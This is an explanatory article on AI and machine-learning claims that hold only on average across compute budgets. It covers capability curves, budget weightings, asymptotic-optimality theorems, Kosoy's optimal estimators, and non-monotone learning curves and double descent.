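# Claims about AI behavior that hold only on average across compute budgets

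## What does it mean for a claim to hold only on average across compute budgets?

A claim about an AI system holds only on average across compute budgets when it is true of the mean over a range of budgets but false at some budgets in that range. A compute budget is a limit on what a system may use, such as training computation, training examples, running time, money, attempts at a task, or tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). People who test AI systems often combine results from several budgets into a single number, then conclude that more compute helps or that one system beats another. Such a conclusion can be correct and still mislead someone who runs the system at one particular budget.

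### Budgets and capability curves

Budgets apply at two stages. The training budget is the computation or data that goes into making a model, and the inference budget is what the finished model may use on a task. The unit varies by field. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) counts training examples. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which programs had 20 minutes of running time to learn each dataset. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) caps the tokens that four language models could generate per question, at seven levels from 64 to 4,096. Even with the same unit and total, scores may depend on how the budget is divided, such as whether a model uses a million tokens on one long attempt or on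 ten short ones.

A capability curve is a system's score as a function of its budget. The name follows *More compute, more capability*, an account of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A plateau is the part of a curve where more budget brings almost no gain. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower bound on what the system can do. In one of AISI's suites of hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens.

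A curve is monotone if it never gets worse as the budget grows. For some published curves, the scoring method guarantees this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) credits each run with its best score so far, so a model that replaces a right answer with a wrong one keeps the credit for the right one. For runs without feedback, the paper also tries scoring the first or the last answer. Solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, and dropped most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. A curve built from best-so-far scores is therefore poor evidence that extra compute never hurts.

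Two curves can also meet at a crossover, a budget at which the ranking of the systems reverses. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term "dominates" for a curve that stays ahead at every size considered. Researchers have studied crossing curves since the 1970s, sometimes under the name "scissor effect", according to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021).

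### Four forms of claim

Take the claim that system B scores at least as high as system A. Write A(b) and B(b) for their scores at budget b. The claim can take four forms:

- At every budget: B(b) ≥ A(b) for each b in a stated range.
- On average: the weighted mean of B(b) over the range is at least the weighted mean of A(b). The weighting w(b) fixes how much each budget counts; the weights are never negative and add up to 1.
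- At all sufficiently large budgets: there is some budget b₀ such that B(b) ≥ A(b) from b₀ upward. Nobody need know what b₀ is.
- At one chosen budget: B(b*) ≥ A(b*) for a particular b* in the range.

The claim at every budget implies the other forms. If it is true, the claim also holds on average under any weighting and at any chosen budget in the range, and if the range has no upper end, b₀ can be the lowest budget. None of the weaker forms implies the claim at every budget, and none implies another without extra information.

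A claim about sufficiently large budgets is compatible with failure at every budget anyone can afford, because b₀ may lie beyond them. It covers a chosen budget only if that budget is known to be at least b₀. A claim on average implies that B at least matches A at some budget, since B's mean would trail if B trailed at every budget that carries weight, but it doesn't identify which budget. A claim at one chosen budget is the extreme case of an average, with all the weight on b*, so a claim that holds under every possible weighting holds at every budget.

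If B's score never falls as the budget grows, and B scores 0.50 at 10,000 tokens, then it scores at least 0.50 at every larger budget. But outscoring another system at one budget doesn't guarantee outscoring it at a larger one, because two curves can cross even if both always rise.

### Two systems at four budgets

These invented scores show the forms coming apart:

| Budget (tokens) | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score | Share of use |
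|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.50 | A | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0.90 | B | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.66 | 0.98 | B | 0.05 |

With the four budgets weighted equally, B averages 0.645 and A averages 0.63, but B scores lower than A at two of the four. "B beats A" is therefore true on average but false as a claim about every budget. As a claim about a single budget, it is true at 100,000 tokens and false at 10,000. It is true at every budget in the table from 100,000 tokens up, but four measurements aren't enough to tell whether it holds past a million.

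If we weight the budgets by use and 70% of requests run at 1,000 tokens, A has the higher average, 0.609 to 0.334, even though the scores at each budget haven't changed.

The crossover lies somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the data are not enough to place it more precisely. Drawing straight lines between the measured points puts it near 21,000 tokens on a logarithmic axis (where each tenfold increase takes up the same width) and near 38,000 on an ordinary one. Crossovers do occur in real systems. In the case studies in *Show Your Work* (2019), the best model consistently depended on the budget, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson found the same on all three of their benchmarks.

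Instead of choosing a budget, one could fix a target score and compare how much compute each system needs to reach it, but the winner can then depend on the target. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, which describes a platform for testing optimization algorithms, prefer fixed targets because "ten times faster" has a clear meaning, which "half the error" often lacks. In the table, A reaches 0.60 with 1,000 tokens while B needs more than 10,000, but B reaches 0.90 with 100,000 tokens and A never does.

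### Choosing a weighting

An average over budgets is defined only once each budget b has a weight w(b). One natural reading of w(b) is the probability that the budget turns out to be b. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, use this reading to train a language model whose reasoning may be stopped early, for example because a service is busy. The weighted mean is then the model's expected score when the stopping point isn't known in advance. They trained with budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and compared three weightings: all the weight on 8,000, equal weights, and weights proportional to length (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4). Equal weights did best at small budgets, and all three weightings did about equally well at large ones. So the choice of weights can affect how a system behaves when developers train with them,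 as well as how a finished system is judged.

"Equal weight" is ambiguous too, because it can mean equal weight per token or per tenfold increase in tokens. The two differ greatly over a wide range. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, for instance, about 90% of the tokens lie in the last tenfold step. Suppose that in the example no one will use more than 100,000 tokens, and that the measured points are joined by straight lines on whichever axis is in use. A then has the higher mean per tenfold increase (0.62 to 0.525), but B has the higher mean per token (0.668 to 0.628). Both calculations use the same six scores, so readers of a report that gave only "the mean from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens" couldn't tell whether A or B did better.

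Liu and colleagues ran a competition with an explicit weighting over time. The score at time t counted in proportion to 1/(t + t₀), with t₀ set to 60 seconds and a time limit of 1,200 seconds. Half of the total weight therefore fell on roughly the first 215 seconds. The organizers chose this deliberately because they wanted programs that learn fast. A very large t₀ would have given every second roughly equal weight, and a t₀ near zero would have put nearly all the weight on the start. On one dataset, changing t₀ swapped the order of two teams, but the final ranking, which averaged ranks over ten datasets, hardly changed.

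Liu and colleagues also note that changing t₀ can reverse the ranking of two teams on a dataset only if their curves cross. The same is true of any change in weighting, because a system that is ahead at every budget is ahead in every weighted average. If each system is strictly ahead at some budget, then each comes out ahead under some weighting, such as one that puts all the weight on a budget where it leads.

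*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) provides a milder real case. It compares ways of prompting Grok-3 to plan trips. One method, PDP, shows the model pairs of better and worse reasoning; another, LEAP, gives it principles drawn from earlier mistakes. At the largest budget, PDP's plans met 90.2% of the constraints and LEAP's met 87.9%. Averaged over the budgets tested, LEAP was ahead, 76.8% to 76.0%. That 0.8-point difference could easily be noise, but anyone choosing by the average would pick the method that does worse at the largest budget.

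### What an average does license

A claim that holds on average limits how widely it can fail by a large amount, provided that the average is of the violation at each budget. Let v(b) be the violation at budget b, meaning the amount by which the claim fails there, or zero where it holds. Let e be the weighted mean of v. For any d > 0, budgets with a violation of at least d contribute at least d times their combined weight to e, and the other budgets contribute zero or more. So the combined weight of budgets with a violation of at least d is at most e/d, which is Markov's inequality. A mean violation of 0.01 leaves at most 10% of the weight on budgets where the claim fails by 0.1 or more.

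In the two-system example, the claim that B is at least as good as A has violations of 0.40, 0.12, 0 and 0 at the four budgets, so e is 0.13 with equal weights. The inequality implies that B trails by 0.40 or more at no more than 32.5% of the budgets, and the true share is 25%. For a deficit of 0.12 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative, while the true share is 50%.

The headline number is usually the mean lead instead, which is much weaker evidence. B's mean lead in the example is 0.015, but large wins at high budgets have cancelled large losses at low ones. If scores run from 0 to 1, B could have that mean lead while trailing by 0.40 at about 70% of the budgets by weight, as long as it led by 1.00 at the rest. Bounding the failures requires the mean violation, which counts wins as zero.

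Even when the mean violation is small, a particular budget can fail completely. If 1,000 budgets have equal weight and the mean violation is 0.01, on a scale where 1 is complete failure, any ten of them can be complete failures. A mean violation of e limits each budget's violation to at most e divided by that budget's weight, so it constrains only budgets whose weight is larger than e. In this example, a budget that carried half the weight would have a violation of at most 0.02. Whether that kind of protection is enough for a safety threshold is a separate dispute.

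### Averages over tasks and over runs

Most scores are already averages over something other than budget. A benchmark score at a single budget is a mean over tasks, and often over repeated runs of each task. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, ran each task five times under each condition. The training objective of Qi and colleagues averages over budgets, questions, and the different lines of reasoning a model may produce for the same question. Loog and Viering make corresponding distinctions for training. Their individual curve follows one training set at each size, their expected curve averages over many random training sets, and their problem-average curve also averages over different learning problems.

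Taking these means in a different order doesn't change the final number, but a claim that holds after averaging over one variable may fail for individual cases. Suppose a model solves only the first of two tasks at a small budget and only the second at a large one. Its mean score is 0.5 at both budgets, so its capability curve is flat and therefore monotone, even though the model does worse on the first task at the larger budget. Averages over tasks also hide losses between generations of models. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though their average scores improve.

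It can also be hard to tell an effect of the budget from luck. Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran each question once at each token cap and called a question non-monotone for a model if a right answer turned wrong at some larger cap. For the smallest model, 25.8% of graduate-level science questions were non-monotone, and 19.1% were after they excluded answers that the cap had cut off. They had switched off random sampling to make the outputs deterministic. But if the cap does nothing except cut text off, a deterministic model that finishes its answer under a small cap should give the same answer under a larger one. Reversals among finished answers therefore suggest that some run-to-run variation remained, and one run per cap isn't enough to separate it from a real effect of the budget.

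## Which theorems guarantee good behavior only on average over budgets?

Several theorems about learning and computation guarantee good behavior on average over budgets but allow failure at particular budgets. The simplest concern regret, which is the reward a learner gives up compared with the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions. Here the budget is the number of steps the learner has taken. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

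*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example of what this does not rule out. A learner repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. It pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good lever at every other step. After a million steps it has made 20 bad pulls, an average loss of 0.00002 per step, and after a billion steps it has made 30. The average loss goes to zero, but the bad pulls never stop, and each one loses 1, the most possible in a single step. The Markov bound permits this because the bad pulls become rarer over time.

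### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask what it would mean for an agent to learn to act optimally in an unknown environment. They measure a policy by its value, which is its future reward, discounted so that later rewards count for less and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let g(t) be the value of the best policy from step t on, minus the value of the agent's own policy. Lattimore and Hutter define the first two properties below, and Leike and colleagues add the third. Each must hold in every environment of a stated class.

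- Strong asymptotic optimality: g(t) goes to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of g(1), ..., g(n) goes to zero as n grows.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected value of g(t), over all the randomness in the agent and the environment, goes to zero.

The strong property covers all sufficiently large budgets, since the gap eventually stays below any given tolerance. The weak property covers only the average gap over steps, with every step weighted equally. The property in mean averages over possible runs instead of steps, so large gaps may recur forever if their probability shrinks to zero.

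The strong property implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. In the lever game, the learner that errs at powers of two satisfies the weak property. It fails the property in mean because nothing in the game is random and the gap at every power of two is at least 1 − γ, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ.

Lattimore and Hutter prove three impossibility results for the class of all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate. One is that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal if the discounting is computable. In their example, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. Each long stretch of "down" opens a gap, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing such stretches. A second environment is identical up to that point, but after it a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never plays a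 stretch that long, so it never discovers the reward, and its gap is at least 1/4 from then on.

Second, no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because a program can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 only for the action the policy doesn't choose. Third, if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. This discounting makes the agent look further ahead as time passes. A thorough test that starts at step t has to run until about step 2t, so an agent that keeps running such tests spends a fixed share of its time on them.

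They do construct a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. The policy keeps a list of all the environments in the class and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step k it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k steps. With natural logarithms, this gives roughly 100 exploratory steps in the first million. The policy keeps starting bursts forever, but the share of time they take up goes to zero. The policy isn't computable, partly because no program can reliably find the first environment that fits the history.

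The first impossibility result doesn't cover policies that choose at random, and Leike and colleagues left open whether such a policy could be strongly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that one can be, for agents that look only a bounded distance ahead. The agent's probability of exploring goes to zero. The guarantee applies to value, which averages over the agent's own future random choices, so it still allows bad actions to keep occurring at an ever lower rate.

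Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from those it still considers possible, weighted by their current probability. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an intuition for why this works. Some candidate environments are harmless to draw because their best policy is also nearly best in the true environment. Others predict more or less reward than the true environment gives, and the rewards the agent receives lower their probability.

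Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, but it isn't strongly optimal. In a counterexample, the agent keeps testing a detour that could yield a reward only after two steps. After the first step, the best move in the true environment is to turn back, but the agent has committed to the sampled policy and takes the second step too. Its value therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, infinitely often.

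Optimality in mean implies that regret per step vanishes if the discounting meets some conditions and the agent can recover from its mistakes. The lever game shows that the converse is false. Without recovery, all these notions of optimality are much less appealing. An agent in a trap it can't leave has a gap of zero, because every action is equally bad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a weakly optimal agent will try nearly everything, assuming roughly that the true environment has no "heaven" where rewards stay maximal. The agent follows every computable deterministic policy for any given number of steps, infinitely often, from any kind of situation that recurs regularly. If one of those policies leads into a trap, the average guarantee doesn't keep the agent out of it.

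The theorem about Thompson sampling also gives no rate of convergence, which matters when the budget is finite. Leike and colleagues describe a game with one safe lever that gives a reward of 1 − ε and n other levers, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. The agent doesn't know which one is best. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future enough pulls the safe lever forever, while Thompson sampling tries about n/2 levers before it finds the best one. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the search loses about 500 units of reward if the agent draws a new sample after every pull. The safe lever gives only 0.01 less per step than the best one, so Thompson sampling needs about 50,000 steps to collect more total reward than the safe lever would.

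### Kosoy's optimal estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) treats computation as the budget and opens with the question of whether 7614829 is prime. The answer is fixed, but someone limited to mental arithmetic can only rule out a few small divisors, which gives a probability of about 22% that the number is prime. With more time they could test more divisors until the probability reached 0 or 1 (here 0, because the number is 271 × 28,099). The example is informal, since fast tests for primality exist and the theory is about harder problems.

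A problem in Kosoy's sense consists of a function f, which gives the correct answer f(x) to each question x, and a probability distribution over questions for each problem size J. An estimator P receives the question, the size J and a budget k, and must run in time polynomial in J and k. Its error, err_P(J,k), is the mean of (P − f)² over questions of size J and over any random bits that P uses. P is optimal if, for every rival Q under the same restrictions, there is an allowed excess e(J,k) such that

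err_P(J,k) ≤ err_Q(J,k) + e(J,k) for all J and k.

Some excess is unavoidable because a rival can memorize the answers to finitely many questions. A rival may also use any fixed polynomial amount of time, such as k² or k¹⁰ steps, so k is not a strict time limit.

The theory works with several conditions on the excess. For Kosoy's general existence theorems, there must be a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every J,

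Σ e(J,k)/(k log k) ≤ M log log p(J),

where the sum runs over all k from 2 upward and logarithms are to base 2. M and p may depend on the rival but not on J.

The factor 1/(k log k) weights budgets so that each squaring of the budget, such as from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million, gets about the same total weight, 0.48. This is a third meaning of "equal weight", besides equal weight per step and per tenfold increase. Squaring k doubles log k and so adds 1 to log log k, so the weighting is even on a scale of log log k. This scale suits polynomial time because raising any budget to the power c moves it by the same distance, log c.

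The weights have an infinite sum, so a finite bound forces the weighted mean of the excess toward zero as the range of budgets grows. This happens extremely slowly, because the total weight is about 2.4 for budgets up to a million and only 4.3 for budgets up to 10¹⁰⁰.

### Why the average guarantee holds

Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator, if estimators may use advice. Advice is a string that the estimator receives without having to compute it, and that depends on J and k but not on the question. Advice whose length grows like the logarithm of the budget is enough. The estimator treats its advice as a program. For each J and k, the advice is the program of the permitted length that has the lowest mean squared error when run for k steps. Kosoy calls this construction rather trivial and says the difficulty is in finding an error condition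 that makes the estimator optimal.

To see why the condition works, let z(k) be the estimator's error at budget k for a fixed J. This is the lowest error achievable with that budget. For a yes-or-no problem, z(k) lies between 0 and 1.

The first step is that z essentially falls as the budget grows, because a program that fits into a small budget is still available at a larger one. Kosoy needs only that z(k′) ≤ z(k) once k′ exceeds some polynomial in J and k.

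The second step compares P with its rival, Q. Because Q is a fixed polynomial-time algorithm, its program, with its advice, is among the candidates at some polynomially larger budget k′. P at budget k′ is therefore at least as good as Q at budget k, so P's excess at k is at most z(k) − z(k′), the amount P would gain from polynomially more time.

The third step adds up these gains. Suppose k′ is k², and start from a budget of 16. The gains are z(16) − z(256), then z(256) − z(65,536), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is at most z(16), which is at most 1. Kosoy treats all starting budgets at once by integrating over u = log log k. If k′ is k^c, the gain is z at u minus z at u + log c. The integrals of these two terms cancel except over an initial interval of length log c, so the total gain is at most log c times the largest value of z.

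The right-hand side of the condition comes from the dependence on J. k^c must exceed a polynomial in both J and k, even when k is small and J is large. The exponent c must therefore grow like log p(J), so log c grows like log log p(J).

None of these steps limits the gain at a single budget. Suppose that for some J the best achievable error is 1/4 (the error of always answering 1/2 to a yes-or-no question) until the budget reaches 10¹² steps, and then drops to zero. A rival allowed k² steps at budget k solves the problem from k = 10⁶ onward. P's error is 1/4 higher than the rival's at every budget from 10⁶ up to 10¹², but this adds only about 0.12 to the sum.

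### A version without free advice

The advice in Theorem 5.1 may take a great deal of computation to find, or may even be impossible to compute. Theorem 5.2 removes this difficulty for samplable problems, where an efficient program can generate random questions together with estimates of their answers that are approximately right on average. If the sampler needs no advice, the estimator doesn't either, so it is what complexity theorists call a uniform algorithm.

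The uniform estimator searches for a good program instead of being given one. Let L be log(k + 2), rounded down. The estimator draws L⁴ sample questions with estimated answers, runs every program of up to L bits for k steps on each question, and picks the program with the lowest mean squared error. It then runs that program on the actual question. For k = 1,022, L is 10, so there are 2,047 programs and 10,000 samples, and the search takes about 20 billion steps. This is far more than k, but still polynomial in k.

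Such a search could choose a bad program that scored well by luck. Kosoy bounds the probability that a given program's score on the samples is off by more than about 1/L, apart from errors in the sampler. This probability falls like 2 to the power −aL² for some constant a > 0, while the number of programs grows only like 2 to the power L, so for large L it is unlikely that any score is badly misleading. The search adds an excess of order 1/L, which is small enough for the sum over budgets to stay finite. The rest of the argument is the same as for Theorem 5.1, and the result has the same weakness at individual budgets.

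### Failures that the condition permits

The condition allows maximal excess error at every power of two. Let e(J,k) be 1 when k is 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise. The sum is then 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/24 + 1/64 + ..., which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. So any optimal estimator for a yes-or-no problem would still be optimal if it were changed to return useless answers whenever k is a power of two. People who test language models often use powers of two as budgets, as Guedes de Souza and Panisson did for their smallest and largest token caps.

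The estimator constructed for Theorem 5.1 probably doesn't fail in this scattered way, since a program that finishes within k steps also finishes within k + 1. Its failures are more likely to come in blocks just below a budget where the best achievable error drops, which the condition also permits. A block of budgets from N to N^(1+d) has a total weight of about 0.69 × ln(1+d), which is less than 0.69 × d, so the condition allows infinitely many widely spaced blocks if their values of d have a finite sum.

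For example, the blocks could run from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵, and from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁵, with the starting exponent continuing to double each time. The d's are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each block covers a 100,000-fold range of budgets, and the estimator may fail completely at every budget in every block.

Kosoy also defines a stricter "monotone" condition. It replaces e(J,k) in the sum with the largest excess at any budget from k upward, so a single late failure counts against every earlier budget as well. Here is how the two conditions treat some patterns of maximal failure:

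| Budgets with maximal excess | Approximate sum | Averaged condition | Monotone condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every power of two | 0.69 | Permitted | Excluded |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵, 10²⁰ to 10²⁵, 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁵, ... | 0.60 | Permitted | Excluded |
| Infinitely many separate blocks from N to N^1.1 | Infinite | Excluded | Excluded |
| Every budget up to 2^((log J)³) | 1.44 log log J + 0.3 | Permitted | Permitted |

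The last row is the most damaging in practice. For problems of size J = 1,000, it allows complete failure at every budget up to about 10²⁹⁸. More generally, both conditions allow failure at all budgets up to 2^((log J)^m) for any fixed m, which is called a quasi-polynomial bound. Kosoy makes the related observation that the averaged condition treats a function that takes quasi-polynomial time to compute as if it were completely certain. Neither condition gives any assurance at a budget of J² or J¹⁰ steps, however large J becomes.

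For a fixed J, the monotone condition turns the bound on the average into a bound on the excess at each budget, because the largest later excess at k, times the total weight up to k, can't exceed the right-hand side. But this bound is very weak. If the right-hand side is 1, it guarantees an excess below 0.1 only for budgets with more than about 360,000 digits.

In Theorem 5.2, the sampler's errors must satisfy the monotone condition, while the resulting estimator satisfies only the averaged one. The proof compares P at budget k with P at all sufficiently larger budgets, and a sampler with recurring bad budgets would invalidate that comparison.

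### What a guarantee at every budget would need

A guarantee at every budget needs a separate limit on each e(J,k), with known constants, over a stated range of J and k. The proof of Theorem 5.1 suggests one way to get it. The excess is at most what P would gain from polynomially more time, so it would be enough to know that this gain is small everywhere. For instance, if P at budget k² is at least as good as a rival at budget k, and z never falls by more than 0.01 between k and k², then P never trails that rival by more than 0.01. The limit on z is an assumption about the problem, and it fails wherever the best achievable error drops suddenly.

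Another way is to prove that the problem is too hard for extra time to help. Kosoy gives an example based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Such a function can be used to construct a yes-or-no question that no polynomial-time algorithm answers noticeably better than a coin flip. Always answering 1/2 is then optimal, and its excess eventually falls below 1/k^d for every power d.

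That rules out recurring large failures, but only at sufficiently large budgets, and it depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. A claim about every budget would also need a concrete limit on how well any program can do in a given number of steps. Kosoy expects constructing explicit optimal estimators to be hard in general, because each one requires a proof that no other efficient estimator does better.

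One can also keep the average guarantee and choose the budget at random. If the probability of budget k is proportional to 1/(k log k), the expected excess is exactly the weighted mean that the condition controls. Kosoy uses this in a proof about problems whose yes-or-no answer depends only on the size J. Given a uniform sampler of questions and a uniform optimal estimator for such a problem, one can draw a budget at random from a quasi-polynomial range, run the estimator there, and get the right answer with probability at least 2/3. This would be a quasi-polynomial algorithm for the problem, so if no such algorithm exists and the problem has a uniform sampler, it has no uniform optimal estimator, even under the averaged condition.

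## Does more data always improve a learner?

Some standard learning methods get worse on average when they receive one more training example, even though they converge to the best possible answer as the data grow. The budget is the number of training examples, n, and the curve shows the learner's risk, which is its expected loss on new cases, averaged over all random training sets of size n. A learner is consistent if its risk approaches the lowest achievable value as n grows. Because this definition only constrains the limit, a consistent learner's risk can still rise from n to n + 1 infinitely often.

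Error bounds in learning theory also don't guarantee that more data always improves a learner. They typically cap the excess risk at a multiple of 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The cap falls as n grows, but the risk can still rise at some points while staying below it. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, point out that having such a bound doesn't imply never getting worse with more data, or vice versa. For example, a classifier that memorizes its training examples and gives a default answer everywhere else never gets worse on average, but it has no general guarantee of learning anything.

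### An example with two data points

Loog and colleagues use least squares to fit a line through the origin, y = hx. Their data contain only two distinct points. The common point b has x = 0.1 and y = 1, and the rare point a, which occurs with probability q = 0.00001, has x = 1 and y = 1. A slope of 10 fits b exactly and a slope of 1 fits a exactly, so no such line fits both.

If the training set contains only b's, the learner picks h = 10. Its squared error is then 0 on b and 81 on a, so its risk is about 81q. If the training set contains one a and n − 1 b's, the a pulls the slope down, because its larger input gives it 100 times the influence of a single b. The squared error on b is then 0.81/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))², and almost all new cases are b's. A training set of size n contains an a with probability of about nq, so as long as nq is small,

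risk ≈ q × [81 + 0.81n/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))²].

This gives a risk of 81.8q for one example and 82.6q for two. The second example almost doubles the chance that the training set contains an a, but it only reduces the resulting error on b from 0.81 to 0.79. The risk keeps rising until n = 99, where it is about 101q, or 25% above its limit of 80.9q. After that, additional b's reduce the influence of an a faster than the chance of drawing an a grows. The risk doesn't return to its one-example level until n is about 9,000.

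For each sample size n, Loog and colleagues construct a distribution of this kind on which the next example hurts. So there is no sample size beyond which least squares is safe on every distribution. They prove the same for the absolute loss and for the hinge loss, which support vector machines (a common type of classifier) minimize. In each case, they judge the learner by the loss it minimizes. One of their curves for the absolute loss looks like a sawtooth, and Loog and Viering report a later finding that it goes up and down forever.

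Their negative results also cover estimating the variance of a normal distribution with a known mean, but those results allow the data to come from any distribution. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) prove that if the data are normal, the expected error (measured by log loss) never rises as the sample grows. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro derived all of the paper's results.

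An average over problems can also hide a rise in loss. Loog and Viering describe a learner that estimates a coin's probability of heads and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. If the coin is fair, the initial estimate of 1/2 is already correct, and its expected log loss is 0.693. One flip moves the estimate to 1/3 or 2/3, which raises the expected loss to 0.752. But averaged over coins of every bias, the first flip lowers the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.637.

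### Double descent

A more familiar failure occurs when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters. Researchers first saw it in 1989, in a linear classifier, and called it peaking. Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to a related pattern in 2019 under the name "double descent". As they enlarged the model while holding the data fixed, the error fell, rose to a peak where the model could only just fit the training data, and fell again.

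In least-squares regression, this happens as follows:

1. With far fewer parameters than examples, the model can't fit every example exactly, so much of the noise averages out.
2. With about as many parameters as examples, essentially one setting of the parameters fits the data exactly. The model has to use it, even if fitting the noise takes huge coefficients.
3. With many more parameters than examples, many settings fit exactly. The usual method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which is much less sensitive to noise.

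If we hold the model fixed and add data, these stages occur in reverse. A model that starts with far more parameters than examples approaches the peak as the data grow, so more data makes it perform worse. Loog and Viering note that the term "sample-wise double descent" now covers such peaks in deep neural networks too, citing *Deep Double Descent* by Nakkiran and colleagues (2019). In nonlinear models, the location of the peak can be less obvious. It may occur where the number of examples matches the number of inputs, the number of parameters, or at both points.

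For linear regression we can calculate the peak. Suppose that there are d inputs, each an independent standard normal variable, and that the output is a linear function of them plus noise with variance σ². Let B be the sum of the squares of the true coefficients. The expected risk, not counting the unavoidable noise in new cases, is

- B(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1) if n is at most d − 2;
- σ²d/(n − d − 1) if n is at least d + 2.

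The term with B is the error from directions in the input space that the data don't yet cover, and it shrinks steadily as data are added. The terms with σ² are the error from fitting noise, and they become very large near n = d. To estimate the coefficient in each direction, least squares divides by how much the training inputs vary in that direction. When n is close to d, the inputs almost always vary very little in some direction, so the division greatly magnifies the noise.

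Ridge regression, a form of regularization, limits this by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. If the inputs have a spread of s in some direction, plain least squares multiplies the noise there by 1/s, which grows without limit as s approaches 0. Ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ). Here are both methods for d = 100, B = 1 and σ² = 0.1. The ridge figures are large-sample approximations and use the best penalty for this problem, λ = 10.

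| Examples | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 70 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 98 | 9.82 | 0.28 |
| 110 | 1.11 | 0.23 |
| 120 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With least squares, going from 70 to 98 examples would increase the error 18-fold, and it would take about 120 examples to bring the error back to its original level. With ridge regression, every additional batch reduces the error.

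The best penalty depends on the noise and the true coefficients, which nobody knows in practice, and Loog and Viering warn that it needs careful tuning. Regularization also doesn't always help. In another two-point example, Loog and colleagues made a monotone learning curve non-monotone by adding a small penalty.

### How common are badly behaved curves?

Loog and Viering report that many practitioners dismiss these failures as artificial. In 2022, Loog and Viering had little evidence to settle whether that was right. Their survey relies on the first Learning Curves Database rather than a count of its own. That database covered 20 classifiers and, nominally, 246 datasets, and peaking seemed rare in it.

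In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built a larger and finer database covering 28 learning methods and 265 tabular datasets. Training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at each step. The researchers repeated each measurement on 25 different splits of the data. They counted a curve as non-monotone only if its largest rise between any two sizes passed a significance test that corrects for the number of pairs. This test misses small rises, and in the worst case it wrongly flags 5% of monotone curves.

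The headline figure of about 14% "ill-behaved" curves includes curves that always improve but don't show diminishing returns. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, without rescaling the inputs, 11.1% of curves were non-monotone. The same analysis of the older database gives 5.1%, barely above the possible false-positive rate.

The rate varies widely between methods. In the table, "peaking" means the error rises and then recovers, and "dipping" means the error is higher at the largest size than at some smaller one. The tests for the three columns differ in strictness, so the columns don't sum.

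| Method | Non-monotone | Peaking | Dipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 11.1% | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 61.1% | 2.8% | 56.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43.1% | 37.5% | 1.4% |
| Small neural network | 18.1% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

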